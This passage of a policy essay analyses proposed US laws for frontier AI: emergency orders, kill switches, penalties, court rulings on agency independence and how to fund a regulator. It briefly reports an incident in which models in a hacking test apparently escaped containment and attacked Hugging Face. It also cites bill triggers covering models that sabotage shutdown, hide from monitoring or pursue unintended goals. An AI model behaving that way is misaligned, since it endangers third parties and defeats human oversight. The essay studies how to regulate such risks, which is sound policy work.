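Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary issues orders in two stages. The first is a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent to wait. The order must name the model, describe the danger and any repair that would remove it, set out the restrictions and state what would end them. The secretary then needs a full written finding to issue a final order, and a new finding every 90 days to renew it.

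A developer that asked for a hearing could see the information the secretary relied on, and the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence", which the bill doesn't define, supports the order. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds, so a developer might wait 45 days to see a judge. If it earned $50 million a day from the model, a mistaken order could cost it $2.25 billion over that time. The judge could then set the order aside only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. This is a lot of power to give one official, although the expiry dates and the duty to send Congress each order within three days limit it.

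The bigger weakness is that the secretary can act only on a catastrophic risk. The July attack on Hugging Face fell far short of the bill's threshold for one, so the secretary would have had to argue that the same failure of containment was about to cause something far worse. Below that threshold, the July bill relies on companies to follow their auditors' advice.

The revised version that Trahan summarised in November adds tailored corrective orders, which could fill this gap. Such an order might require a developer to repair its test environment before running another hacking exercise, while leaving its products on sale. Officials would hesitate less to issue a corrective order than a shutdown, which would make it more useful as an everyday power. The value of these orders will depend on who can issue them and what they must prove.

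The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX), has a lower threshold. An incident qualifies if a model's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage. It also qualifies, even without harm, if a model sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its abilities or actions from monitoring, or pursues a goal that nobody intended. The secretary's response must be proportionate to the incident. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and maintain the technical means to carry out the response.

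The sponsors introduced their bill days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but the bill may not cover that attack. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in an internal hacking test. The government could argue that the models had left the test once they reached another company's systems. Congress could resolve this by limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

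The SAFE AI Act, the rival proposal from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs and her two co-sponsors, is an outline rather than a bill. Adding near misses to what developers report would help a regulator detect problems. The Act's strength at the later stages of enforcement will depend on how its triggers and appeals are worded, as it does in the other two proposals, which are bills.

### What a recall means for an AI model

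Recalls of household goods reach few of the people who own them. According to figures the CPSC presented in 2017, companies had corrected about 65 percent of recalled products overall but only about 6 percent of those already in consumers' hands. Most of the corrected products were still in shops and warehouses.

A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it far more effectively, because every user depends on the developer's servers. The export-control order of June 2026 is the best example. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company disabled both models late on the Friday of the order. Anthropic planned to begin restoring access on 1 July, the day after the controls ended, according to a notice quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The company withdrew the models from all its customers within a day, and the customers were without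 them for nearly three weeks.

That speed has a cost. If a hospital has built its appointment system on a model, a shutdown stops the appointments too. The AI Kill Switch Act therefore tells officials to consider milder steps when they write their rules:

- slowing the model down;
- disabling one ability;
- suspending the accounts that pose a risk;
- moving dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version.

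Reverting to an earlier version helps only if that version lacks the fault. Officials might not know on the first day whether it does, so a developer should test its fallback versions in advance. The bill also requires a company under an order to preserve the model's weights and activity records, since deleting a dangerous model would destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

Unless an order provides otherwise, the FRONTIER Act extends it to modified copies of the model and to any later model trained in substantial part on the model's outputs or weights. This guards against a developer escaping the order by slightly altering the model and renaming it.

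None of this works once a developer has published the weights, because people who have a copy can ignore any update. An order under the FRONTIER Act binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. It could require the developer to take down its download page, but it would not bind strangers who had already saved a copy, because they are not acting together with the developer. It also would not bind thieves who steal unpublished weights.

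The kill switch bill leaves out models that developers release only as downloads. In an interview published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu called these models "a difficult problem" because people can change them however they want after release. He did not rule out including them in the bill's alert system later.

### How large a penalty must be

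A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it loses. If *G* is the gain from the violation, *p* is the chance of being caught and penalised, and *F* is the penalty, the company is deterred only if the expected penalty, *p* × *F*, is greater than *G*.

Suppose a developer defies an order to stop using a model internally and saves $200 million in engineering costs. If it has a 25 percent chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $200 million ÷ 0.25, or $800 million, to deter it. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $10 million a day, the penalty would reach that figure after 80 days. If a court also made the developer give up its gain, a penalty of $600 million would be enough, but the bill doesn't mention giving up gains.

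A longer violation brings a larger penalty but usually also a larger gain, so it helps to compare the penalty and the gain per day.

| Maximum penalty for one continuing violation | Days to reach $800 million | Largest daily gain it deters at a 25 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day (FRONTIER Act, reporting and audit duties) | 800 | $250,000 |
| $2 million a day (AI Kill Switch Act, other duties) | 400 | $500,000 |
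| $10 million a day (FRONTIER Act, emergency orders) | 80 | $2.5 million |
| $20 million a day (AI Kill Switch Act, emergency orders) | 40 | $5 million |

At the same chance of being caught, the CPSC's cap of $17.15 million would deter only violations worth less than about $4.3 million to the violator, however long they lasted.

A developer earning $50 million a day from a public model could pay even the $20 million penalty and still profit, although it would certainly be caught. A court might raise the total under the FRONTIER Act by counting several violations on the same day. But the other sanctions matter more for a company this profitable. The Attorney General could get an injunction simply by showing that the company had violated the order or was about to, and anyone who wilfully violated it could go to prison for up to 10 years.

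Penalties matter most for violations that are easy to hide, such as failing to report an incident. Raising the chance of detection from 25 to 50 percent has the same effect as doubling the fine, and it deters even a start-up that could never pay $800 million. It also reduces the temptation to rely on enormous fines, which judges may be reluctant to impose and companies will fight hardest. Congress should probably strengthen inspections and whistleblower protection before it raises the penalties further.

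These calculations leave out reputation, lawsuits and the conscience of the people involved, all of which make companies more law-abiding than the formula predicts. They also assume that courts impose the maximum penalty. Under the kill switch bill, officials would have to consider whether a company acted in good faith and whether it disclosed its own violation, which would lower many penalties but encourage companies to report violations.

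### Juries and civil penalties

The Supreme Court made some fines harder for federal agencies to impose in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission had ordered the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm to pay $300,000 for fraud, after a hearing before one of its own judges. The Court held, 6 to 3, that the Seventh Amendment entitled them to a jury trial. The Court reasoned that securities fraud resembled the fraud that ordinary courts had always tried, and that only courts of law had been able to impose fines meant to punish.

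The Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let the government fine employers through its own tribunals for breaking workplace safety rules. Judges had never recognised the duties in those rules before Congress created them. Whether an AI penalty imposed this way would survive a legal challenge therefore depends partly on whether the duty behind it resembles an old claim, such as fraud or negligence, or a new one.

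*Jarkesy* poses little threat to the FRONTIER Act's fines, because the Attorney General would have to sue in federal court to collect them. A developer could probably get a jury to decide whether it had violated an emergency order. But the bill would not let the developer reopen the question of a final order's validity, so the jury might have little to decide except whether the model kept running.

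The AI Kill Switch Act is more open to a jury-trial challenge, since the Homeland Security Department would impose the fines itself after a hearing. The government could argue that a duty to keep an off switch is a new kind of legal duty, like the rules in *Atlas Roofing*. A company accused of misleading officials about an incident would have a stronger claim to a jury trial, because that charge closely resembles fraud. Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring the Attorney General to sue for every fine, as it already does for the CPSC's contested penalties.

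The ruling concerns penalties, so it would not stop a secretary from ordering a company to suspend or repair a model. Delays in imposing fines are also less of a problem when the total grows each day a company defies an order. The larger danger is that an agency short of lawyers will settle for too little to avoid a trial.

### States, private lawsuits and preemption

State attorneys general can act when federal officials don't. California's attorney general, for example, enforces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation of the state's frontier AI law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that developers there must also publish safety plans.

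The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general who opt in sue developers for violating its reporting and audit rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The states would have to notify the federal Attorney General, who could take over in practice by filing a separate case. A federal case would block new state suits over the same violations and freeze existing ones. The states could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A Justice Department friendly to the industry could therefore file a weak case, settle it cheaply and end the states' cases. Only the federal Attorney General could enforce an emergency order.

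In return for this limited role, the states would lose some of their own powers. The bill would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The word "new" could be read to leave existing laws in place, but the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names three of them, including California's, as targets. If Congress means to displace existing laws, it should say so in the bill.

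The June draft was broader than the July clause but temporary. According to DLA Piper, it would have displaced, for three years, state laws specifically regulating the development of any AI model. Its effect on existing laws was unclear. DLA Piper thought it could displace the three state frontier laws, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override state laws such as Illinois's. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told the Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The July clause has no end date, so a weak federal rule could block stronger state rules indefinitely.

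The July bill would still let states enforce general laws, protect children from AI systems, and regulate businesses that use AI. The kill switch bill has no clause displacing state AI laws, but it would exempt the information companies submit from state open-records laws.

Neither bill lets members of the public sue developers who break its rules, but people can still sue under ordinary state law if a product injures them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide, and the company agreed to settle in January 2026. Such cases can compensate families and uncover internal documents a regulator never asked for. But they come after the injury, and they work poorly when the harm is spread over millions of people or when nobody can trace it to one model.

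### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of new enforcement powers can point to actions already taken without them. The FTC has punished false claims about AI, families have sued chatbot makers, and the Commerce Department got two frontier models switched off in an evening. Older laws also have settled meanings and apply to any technology, so no one has to estimate how much computing power makes a model dangerous. The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make American AI less competitive, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

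A related worry is that foreign customers won't depend on models that the U.S. government can turn off. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a Politico article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, mentions a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. But foreign governments were already uneasy because U.S. officials had abruptly imposed restrictions under existing law. A statute that specified the triggers for a shutdown and allowed appeals might reassure them more than no statute would.

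Existing law is less suited to the July attack than to a false advertisement. The FTC would need to show a misleading promise or a substantial injury to consumers, and it usually couldn't fine a first offence. Federal hacking law generally requires intent, which is difficult to prove when no employee told the models to attack anyone. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, but the models were running on their developer's own systems. Hugging Face could sue for its losses, but those might be small compared with the danger. None of these laws clearly authorizes an official to order a developer to stop a test immediately and repair its containment before trying again.

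Existing law therefore deals reasonably well with deception and with injuries to identifiable people, but poorly with dangerous work inside a laboratory. This supports giving government a narrow new power over developers more than it supports a new code for every AI product.

Developers could also benefit from a narrow power. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an official who used another procedure. But officials could try to avoid this limit by giving a different reason for the restriction. If they said, as they did in June, that they were keeping a model from foreigners, a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

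## Legal form, independence and funding

The emergency powers in the House bills would belong to cabinet secretaries, whom the President can dismiss at any time. Developers might therefore expect the secretaries to spare companies with friends in the White House and issue groundless orders against those out of favour. Congress used to address this concern by giving such powers to a commission whose members the President could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. Since June 2026, it has been unable to do so for almost any body that enforces rules.

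### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The FTC Act allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court had upheld that clause.

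In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one President, and that voters can hold him responsible for its use only if he can remove the officials who exercise it. The 1935 Court had avoided this problem by calling the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts rejected those labels, writing that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. The FTC does so when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own hearings, or sues for penalties and refunds.

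Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Kagan and Jackson, argued that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that Congress had created dozens of agencies in reliance on the old rule. She thought accountability to the President was one of several values, including stability and impartiality. She also argued that other safeguards depend on removal protection. A statute can reserve seats for the opposition party and set seven-year terms, but a President who can dismiss anyone can quickly empty those seats.

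Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried that the President now controls these agencies' wide powers to make rules and judge disputes. Congress granted those powers perhaps because it thought the agencies would be independent. Taking the powers back would probably require enough votes to override a veto. If Congress creates an AI regulator now, it knows this in advance and can give the regulator less power.

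Congress should also decide what happens if it adds a removal clause and a court strikes it down. In earlier cases the Supreme Court cut out the invalid clause and left the rest of the agency standing, so the commission would probably keep all its powers but lose its protection from removal. If Congress does not want that, it could write the statute so that particular powers lapse if the clause is struck down.

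### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, could keep her post while she challenged her dismissal. Trump had accused her of mortgage fraud, which she denied. Five justices held that he had to give her notice and a chance to respond before dismissing her, and that the law protecting governors from dismissal without cause is constitutional. They pointed to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had deliberately kept out of the President's control.

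The law firm DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains the exception by saying that the Federal Reserve does not exercise executive power. That is hard to reconcile with its authority, which Sotomayor pointed out, to seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. The history explains the result better. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may now look for precedents from the founding era when another agency claims protection. An AI commission would struggle to find one, since even federal inspection of steamboat boilers, an early form of safety regulation, began only in 1838.

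### Which jobs can still have protected leaders

The Court declined to define the limits of executive power, so only the cases at either end are fairly clear.

| Job | Effect on companies | Can Congress protect the leaders from dismissal? |
|---|---|---|
| Study a question and report to Congress | None | Probably |
| Publish complaints and general advice | Reputation only | Unclear |
| Test models that developers volunteer | Reputation only | Unclear |
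| Test models that developers must hand over | A legal duty to cooperate | Probably not |
| Decide whether a model may be released, or license auditors | Permission or refusal | No, on the Court's reasoning |
| Make rules, order corrections, impose fines or sue | Binding | No |

A passage from Roberts supports the first row. He contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress to legislate. He added that not every body Congress creates has executive power, citing the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University, which have federal charters. According to the National Law Review, a federal appeals court in Washington had suggested six months earlier that removal protection survived only for agencies with "purely advisory functions", such as the Commission on Civil Rights.

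Testing falls between advice and enforcement. It is only speech when developers volunteer, but it becomes part of an order when release depends on the result. Congress could therefore separate testing from decisions about release. A laboratory protected from political interference would report the results, and an official who can be dismissed would decide whether to allow release. The official could still ignore the results but would find it harder to change them.

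A recent case weakens the argument for protecting investigators from removal. Alvin Brown, whom Trump removed from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), sued for his seat. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump* reports that a district court dismissed his case on 31 October 2026, holding that under *Slaughter* the board's members wield executive power. The NTSB cannot regulate anyone, but it can subpoena evidence and it decides appeals from pilots who lose their licences. If the holding depends on the appeals, an AI accident investigator that does not hear appeals might still qualify for protection. If subpoena power is enough, an investigator could not have both protected members and the power to demand a developer's records.

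A body inside the legislative branch has a better claim to independence. The Trump administration tried to remove Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, who works in the Library of Congress. The day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court left her in office but said it was not ruling on the merits, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026). The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) counts legislative-branch agencies among those that may be exempt from the new rule.

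A body in that position lacks enforcement power. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. The case concerned the head of the Government Accountability Office, who serves a 15-year term and whom the President cannot dismiss. A revived Office of Technology Assessment could have similar independence from the White House and could study, test and publish, but it could not order a company to withdraw a model.

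### Protecting the tester instead of the commissioner

*Slaughter* concerned officials at the top of an agency. "Inferior officers" have some authority but work under a superior. A laboratory director appointed by the Commerce secretary would probably be an inferior officer or an ordinary employee. In 1886 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to limit the removal of some inferior officers appointed by department heads, and it has not overruled that decision.

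Congress could therefore let the President dismiss the secretary at will but let the secretary dismiss the chief tester only for cause. This is probably the best remaining way to give a testing body some independence within the executive branch. Testing most needs this protection because a secretary has legitimate reasons to set policy but not to alter test results.

The arrangement may not last. At the hearing in *Slaughter*, the government accepted that its reasoning also applied to inferior officers. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia Law School professor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Supreme Court expands Trump’s power over the federal bureaucracy, with an exception*) that the majority's language was exceptionally broad and made no exception for the civil service. Gorsuch noted as a separate risk that the administration has been moving tens of thousands of posts into a category without the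 usual job protection.

### Substitutes for removal protection

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes several ways Congress can still limit a President's control of an agency. They make it harder for the commission to act, rather than for the President to dismiss its members, and most slow the commission down.

A quorum rule stops an agency from acting with too few members. Combined with Senate confirmation, it gives the Senate some influence, since senators can refuse to fill seats until the President offers acceptable nominees. It also gives a President who dislikes the agency an easy way to disable it. In January 2025 Trump removed Democratic members of the five-seat Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes. According to The Record, this left the board with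 one member and unable to open or close projects, although staff could continue approved work. In D.C. Circuit (2025), an appeals court let the removals stand while the case continued. The board has no power over companies, so a quorum rule can disable even a body that only reviews and reports.

A supermajority rule requires more than a bare majority to act. Suppose an AI commission has five seats, three of them held by the President's party, and needs four votes to issue an order. At least one minority member then has to agree. If the President dismisses both minority members, a rule requiring four votes blocks all orders, while a rule requiring two-thirds of those voting lets the remaining three issue orders on their own. A fixed number therefore gives a President who wants an active commission a reason to keep the minority members, but a President who wants an idle one can still get it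 by dismissing them.

Senate confirmation lets senators reject a nominee who is hostile to the agency's work or too close to the industry, and Democrats will control those votes from January. Presidents can temporarily bypass confirmation by naming acting officials. The administration named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, acting Librarian of Congress, and Perlmutter disputes both that appointment and her own removal. A statute for an AI commission could allow only a confirmed member to serve as its acting chair.

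Procedural duties are probably the most dependable of these tools. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies carry out their work. A President can replace a commissioner quickly, but the replacement still has to publish a proposal to repeal a rule, consider comments and give reasons that a court can review. The same steps delay new rules, which is a serious drawback when models change every few months.

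All four tools favour inaction, and whether that is safe depends on what happens by default when nobody acts, which Congress could decide. For example, an auditor's report could become public after 30 days unless four commissioners voted to withhold it, and a corrective order could stay in force until four voted to lift it. The safeguards would then stay in place even if the commission were disabled. In an emergency, waiting for a fourth vote could be disastrous, so one official should be able to issue a short-term order that expires unless the commission confirms it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has suggested that a President could promise to respect a commission's independence, but no court could enforce the promise.

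### What judges now decide

Judges have become a stronger check on regulators, whoever controls them. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find an agency's expertise persuasive. Congress can still expressly leave a choice to the agency.

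Suppose an AI regulator decides that "loss of control", which the FRONTIER Act leaves undefined, includes a model escaping its test environment. Under *Chevron*, a developer that disagreed would have had to show that this reading was unreasonable. Now that *Chevron* has been overruled, the developer needs only to persuade the judge that another reading is better. But the judge could also reject the reading of a later President's appointee who tried to interpret the duty away. Congress can settle such questions by defining the term or directing the regulator to define it by rule.

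Vague mandates may become even riskier in court. Justice Gorsuch wants the Court to more strictly enforce its limits on giving legislative power to agencies, now that the President controls that power. A statute that told a commission only to keep AI "beneficial" would be vulnerable to challenge. Detailed thresholds are safer in court, but Congress has to keep them up to date.

### The CPSC after the dismissals

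The CPSC is an example of a working agency whose members lost their protection from dismissal. Its statute provides for five commissioners with seven-year terms, no more than three from one party. In May 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democrats, Mary Boyle, Alexander Hoehn-Saric and Richard Trumka Jr. Boyle had called for public education about AI hazards two months earlier. A federal judge reinstated all three in June, but the Supreme Court suspended that order in July.

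When one of the two remaining Republicans left in August, the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, became the only commissioner. The statute requires at least two members for a quorum, so companies have an argument against formal decisions he makes alone. Congress designed the commission as a group of five from both parties, but it had come to resemble an executive agency with a single head ten months before *Slaughter* made the dismissals lawful.

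The CPSC issued a record number of warnings in 2025, many of them about products from Chinese sellers. But in August it withdrew both its section 6(b) proposal and a proposed rule requiring table saws to stop when they touch a hand. The dismissals seem to have changed what the agency worked on more than how much it did. A President could likewise redirect an AI commission from domestic models to foreign ones without reducing how much it published.

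The administration also wants to abolish the CPSC and move its work to the Department of Health and Human Services, under an assistant secretary. Its fiscal 2026 budget proposed the change, which would require an act of Congress. The CPSC was still a separate commission in June 2026, when Sotomayor listed it among the agencies likely to become purely executive. Since the President can now dismiss the leaders either way, the CPSC would lose less independence in a merger than it once would have. It would still lose its minority-party seats, its separate budget and its ability to speak for itself before Congress, and its staff would have to compete with the FDA for a secretary's attention.

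### Non-profit forms

A private body avoids *Slaughter* altogether if it really is private. The President cannot dismiss the directors of an ordinary charity, and the First Amendment protects what it publishes. It can test and rate any model on sale, as Consumer Reports does with cars.

A charity has no power to demand documents and can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. A developer that dislikes a report can withdraw access before the next one. The charity can also be sued for defamation if it makes a damaging mistake. It needs donors too, which is awkward in AI because much of the private funding comes from people who own shares in the companies.

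Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863 as a private body that must investigate scientific questions whenever a government department asks. The government pays the expenses of a study but does not choose the Academy's members or president. When an agency uses the advice of an Academy committee, federal law generally requires the Academy to avoid conflicts of interest, balance the committee's membership and make the report public. An AI academy modeled on this one could advise regulators with some official standing and without political appointees.

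A legally independent body can still depend on government money. The National Academies, as the Academy and its sister bodies are known, rely heavily on federal contracts, and they cut jobs in 2025 after agencies cancelled work. Private money let them conduct a review that no department had requested or could stop. In August 2025, while the Environmental Protection Agency was preparing to abandon its finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, the Academies began reviewing the evidence at their own expense. Their review, published in September, contradicted the agency.

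Calling a body a non-profit does not make it private if the government runs it. In the 1980s Congress created the U.S. Institute of Peace as an "independent nonprofit corporation" for research, training and resolving conflicts abroad, and restricted the President's power to remove its board, according to the court opinion published by FindLaw. That court ruled for the institute after Trump removed board members. The D.C. Circuit (2025) then suspended the ruling, finding that the institute was part of the government for constitutional purposes and probably exercised substantial executive power. The institute's work in foreign affairs may set it apart from a domestic AI laboratory, but a body whose board is appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate has a weak claim to being private. An AI body that wants to rely on non-profit status should have members or universities choose most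 of its board.

### Private regulators under an agency

A third form gives a private body power over companies, under the supervision of an agency. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission approves most of the rules that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes for stockbrokers, and hears appeals from its penalties. Congress used a similar design for horse racing in 2020, when it recognised a private authority to write national rules on doping and track safety under FTC supervision.

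Courts limit how much regulatory power Congress can give private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers help set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, it upheld a revised scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a public commission decided whether to approve them. A private body can therefore help regulate if it works under an agency that makes the final decisions, but how closely the agency must supervise it is a difficult question.

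In 2022 the appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down the racing authority's rule-making power, because the FTC could check the authority's rules against the statute but could not rewrite them. Congress quickly gave the FTC the power to change them, and appeals courts for the Sixth and Eighth Circuits then upheld the revised law. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the revised rule-making power but objected to enforcement, since the private authority could investigate, penalise and sue without the FTC's approval at each stage.

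In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three rulings and told the appeals courts to reconsider them in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which it had just decided. In that case the Court upheld a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. A private non-profit estimates how much money the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission sets the charge that companies pay. The Court found, by six votes to three, that this was not an unlawful delegation because the non-profit advises the agency, which makes the decisions.

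A private AI regulator would be legally secure if the agency could rewrite the regulator's rules and had to review each penalty before it took effect. If a private certifier could keep a model off the market by refusing to certify it, the agency would need to review those refusals in a similar way. The licensed auditors in the FRONTIER Act pose less of a legal problem because developers may reject their advice.

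These safeguards also remove most of the independence that might have made a private regulator attractive. If the agency must make the final decision and the President can dismiss the agency's leaders, the President can control the outcome. A private regulator still offers higher pay, faster hiring and a budget outside the federal one, as FINRA does. These help a body that has to compete for engineers with the companies it regulates, but they don't protect its decisions from White House pressure.

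### Budgets

The agencies that AI proposals copy are far larger than the government's own AI testing unit. The figures below are rounded.

| Body | Annual budget | Staff | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device centre | About $800 million (2024) | Over 2,000 | Taxes and industry fees |
| CPSC | $151 million (2025) | About 500 | Taxes |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | $944 million (2025) | About 2,800 | Industry fees, over four-fifths |
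| CAISI | Up to $10 million (2024) | A few dozen | Taxes |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million, or about $88 million (2025) | Over 100 technical staff | Taxes |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends about $10 million for each commercial reactor in the country, though it also regulates nuclear materials and waste. CAISI's predecessor received about $10 million to cover all of AI. The British institute, which also cannot give companies orders, has several times more. The $100 million a year in the June House draft would bring CAISI's funding roughly level with the British institute's.

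### Appropriations, fees and endowments

Annual appropriations keep a body accountable because Congress must vote on its funding every year, and its income doesn't depend on pleasing companies. But companies can lobby the appropriations committees, and a new majority with other priorities can cut the funding. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by ending its funding, without repealing its statute.

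Fees spread the cost across the industry and can grow with it. In fiscal 2025 the FDA charged about $541,000 to review an application for premarket approval and about $24,000 for a 510(k) notice, with discounts for small firms. An agency funded by fees still depends partly on Congress, because it usually needs congressional permission to spend them. During the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, the FDA stopped accepting new device applications that required a fee.

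Congress can also create permanent funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve up to a legal limit, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement by seven votes to two in 2024. The following February, the bureau's new acting head, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that he would not take the next payment. Guaranteed money protects an agency from Congress, but it helps little if the President chooses a head who doesn't want to spend it. A statute could reduce this risk by making the payments automatic and setting a minimum amount for testing.

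An endowment offers the most protection from both politicians and companies, but it is by far the most expensive option to set up. If a foundation spends 4 percent of its assets a year, it needs $2.5 billion to provide $100 million annually. A smaller endowment could still be worthwhile, since $250 million would yield $10 million a year, enough for an AI academy to choose some of its own studies, as the National Academies did with climate change.

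Government and industry could also fund the commission jointly. The Health Effects Institute, a non-profit that studies air pollution, has long taken roughly half its core funding from the Environmental Protection Agency and half from car makers. In 2000, after industry had questioned a study linking fine particles to early death, the institute published a reanalysis that confirmed the main findings. Industry critics found the reanalysis harder to dismiss because car makers had helped to pay for it. Joint funding works best for resolving disputed facts. Neither government nor industry would be likely to tolerate it for decisions about what a company may sell.

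### Whether fees lead to capture

The FDA's drug fees are the most studied case. Congress introduced them in 1992 in exchange for deadlines by which the agency would try to finish reviews. Reviews became much faster, partly because the fees paid for more staff. Tomas Philipson and colleagues, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), estimated that quicker access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that no more than about 56,000 years of life had been lost, even assuming that faster reviews were responsible for every safety withdrawal among these drugs.

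*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later, such as a withdrawal or a severe new warning. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it but maintained their conclusion. The result suggests that deadlines, rather than fees, cause the problems. Congress could adopt either without the other, but in practice they come together because companies that pay fees expect something in return. The FDA negotiates its targets with industry every five years, when the fee law is due for renewal.

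Banking provides more direct evidence on how funding affects regulators. Fees for bank supervision change abruptly at certain bank sizes, so similar banks pay noticeably different amounts. Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela used these differences in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (2014) and found that banks that paid more took greater risks, which is consistent with regulators being more lenient with the banks that pay them most. The problem is worse when companies can choose their regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Several of those firms failed or nearly failed in the financial crisis, and Congress abolished the office in 2010.

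An AI regulator would have very few companies to charge. If the six signatories of the White House accord shared a $100 million budget equally, each would pay about $17 million. If one left, the regulator would lose a sixth of its income unless the others had to make up the difference. Being able to leave would give each company considerable leverage, but none could easily avoid a compulsory federal levy without giving up frontier models.

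The design of the fee therefore matters more than whether there is one. A fee is less likely to make the regulator lenient if the statute sets the amount, companies owe it whether or not they pass evaluation, and the regulator's total funding stays the same when a company drops out. Companies should also have no part in negotiating the regulator's targets. Congress could keep the rule that appropriations committees approve the total, which lets legislators review the agency's work every year, or it could authorise several years of funding at once, which makes it harder to punish the agency for one unwelcome finding. Multi-year funding seems better for a testing laboratory, because its most useful results will be those that are unwelcome to someone powerful.

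## One body or several

A testing laboratory with secure funding still needs somebody to act on its results, either another part of the same commission or a separate agency. The choice affects what people will tell the government, how fast officials can respond, and how much damage one hostile appointee can do.

### Designs that join the functions

*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a single regulator, preferably with five members because a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view. It would report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of its creation, possibly in classified and public versions. It could investigate, require regular disclosures from companies, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations when Obama was president, suggests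 the commission weigh costs and benefits before making rules. He leaves open whether it should license AI companies and whether they should pay for it.

His 16 notes, which he calls tentative, don't mention a test laboratory or a complaint database. The commission could demand a developer's own test results, but without engineers to repeat the tests, it would have to trust them.

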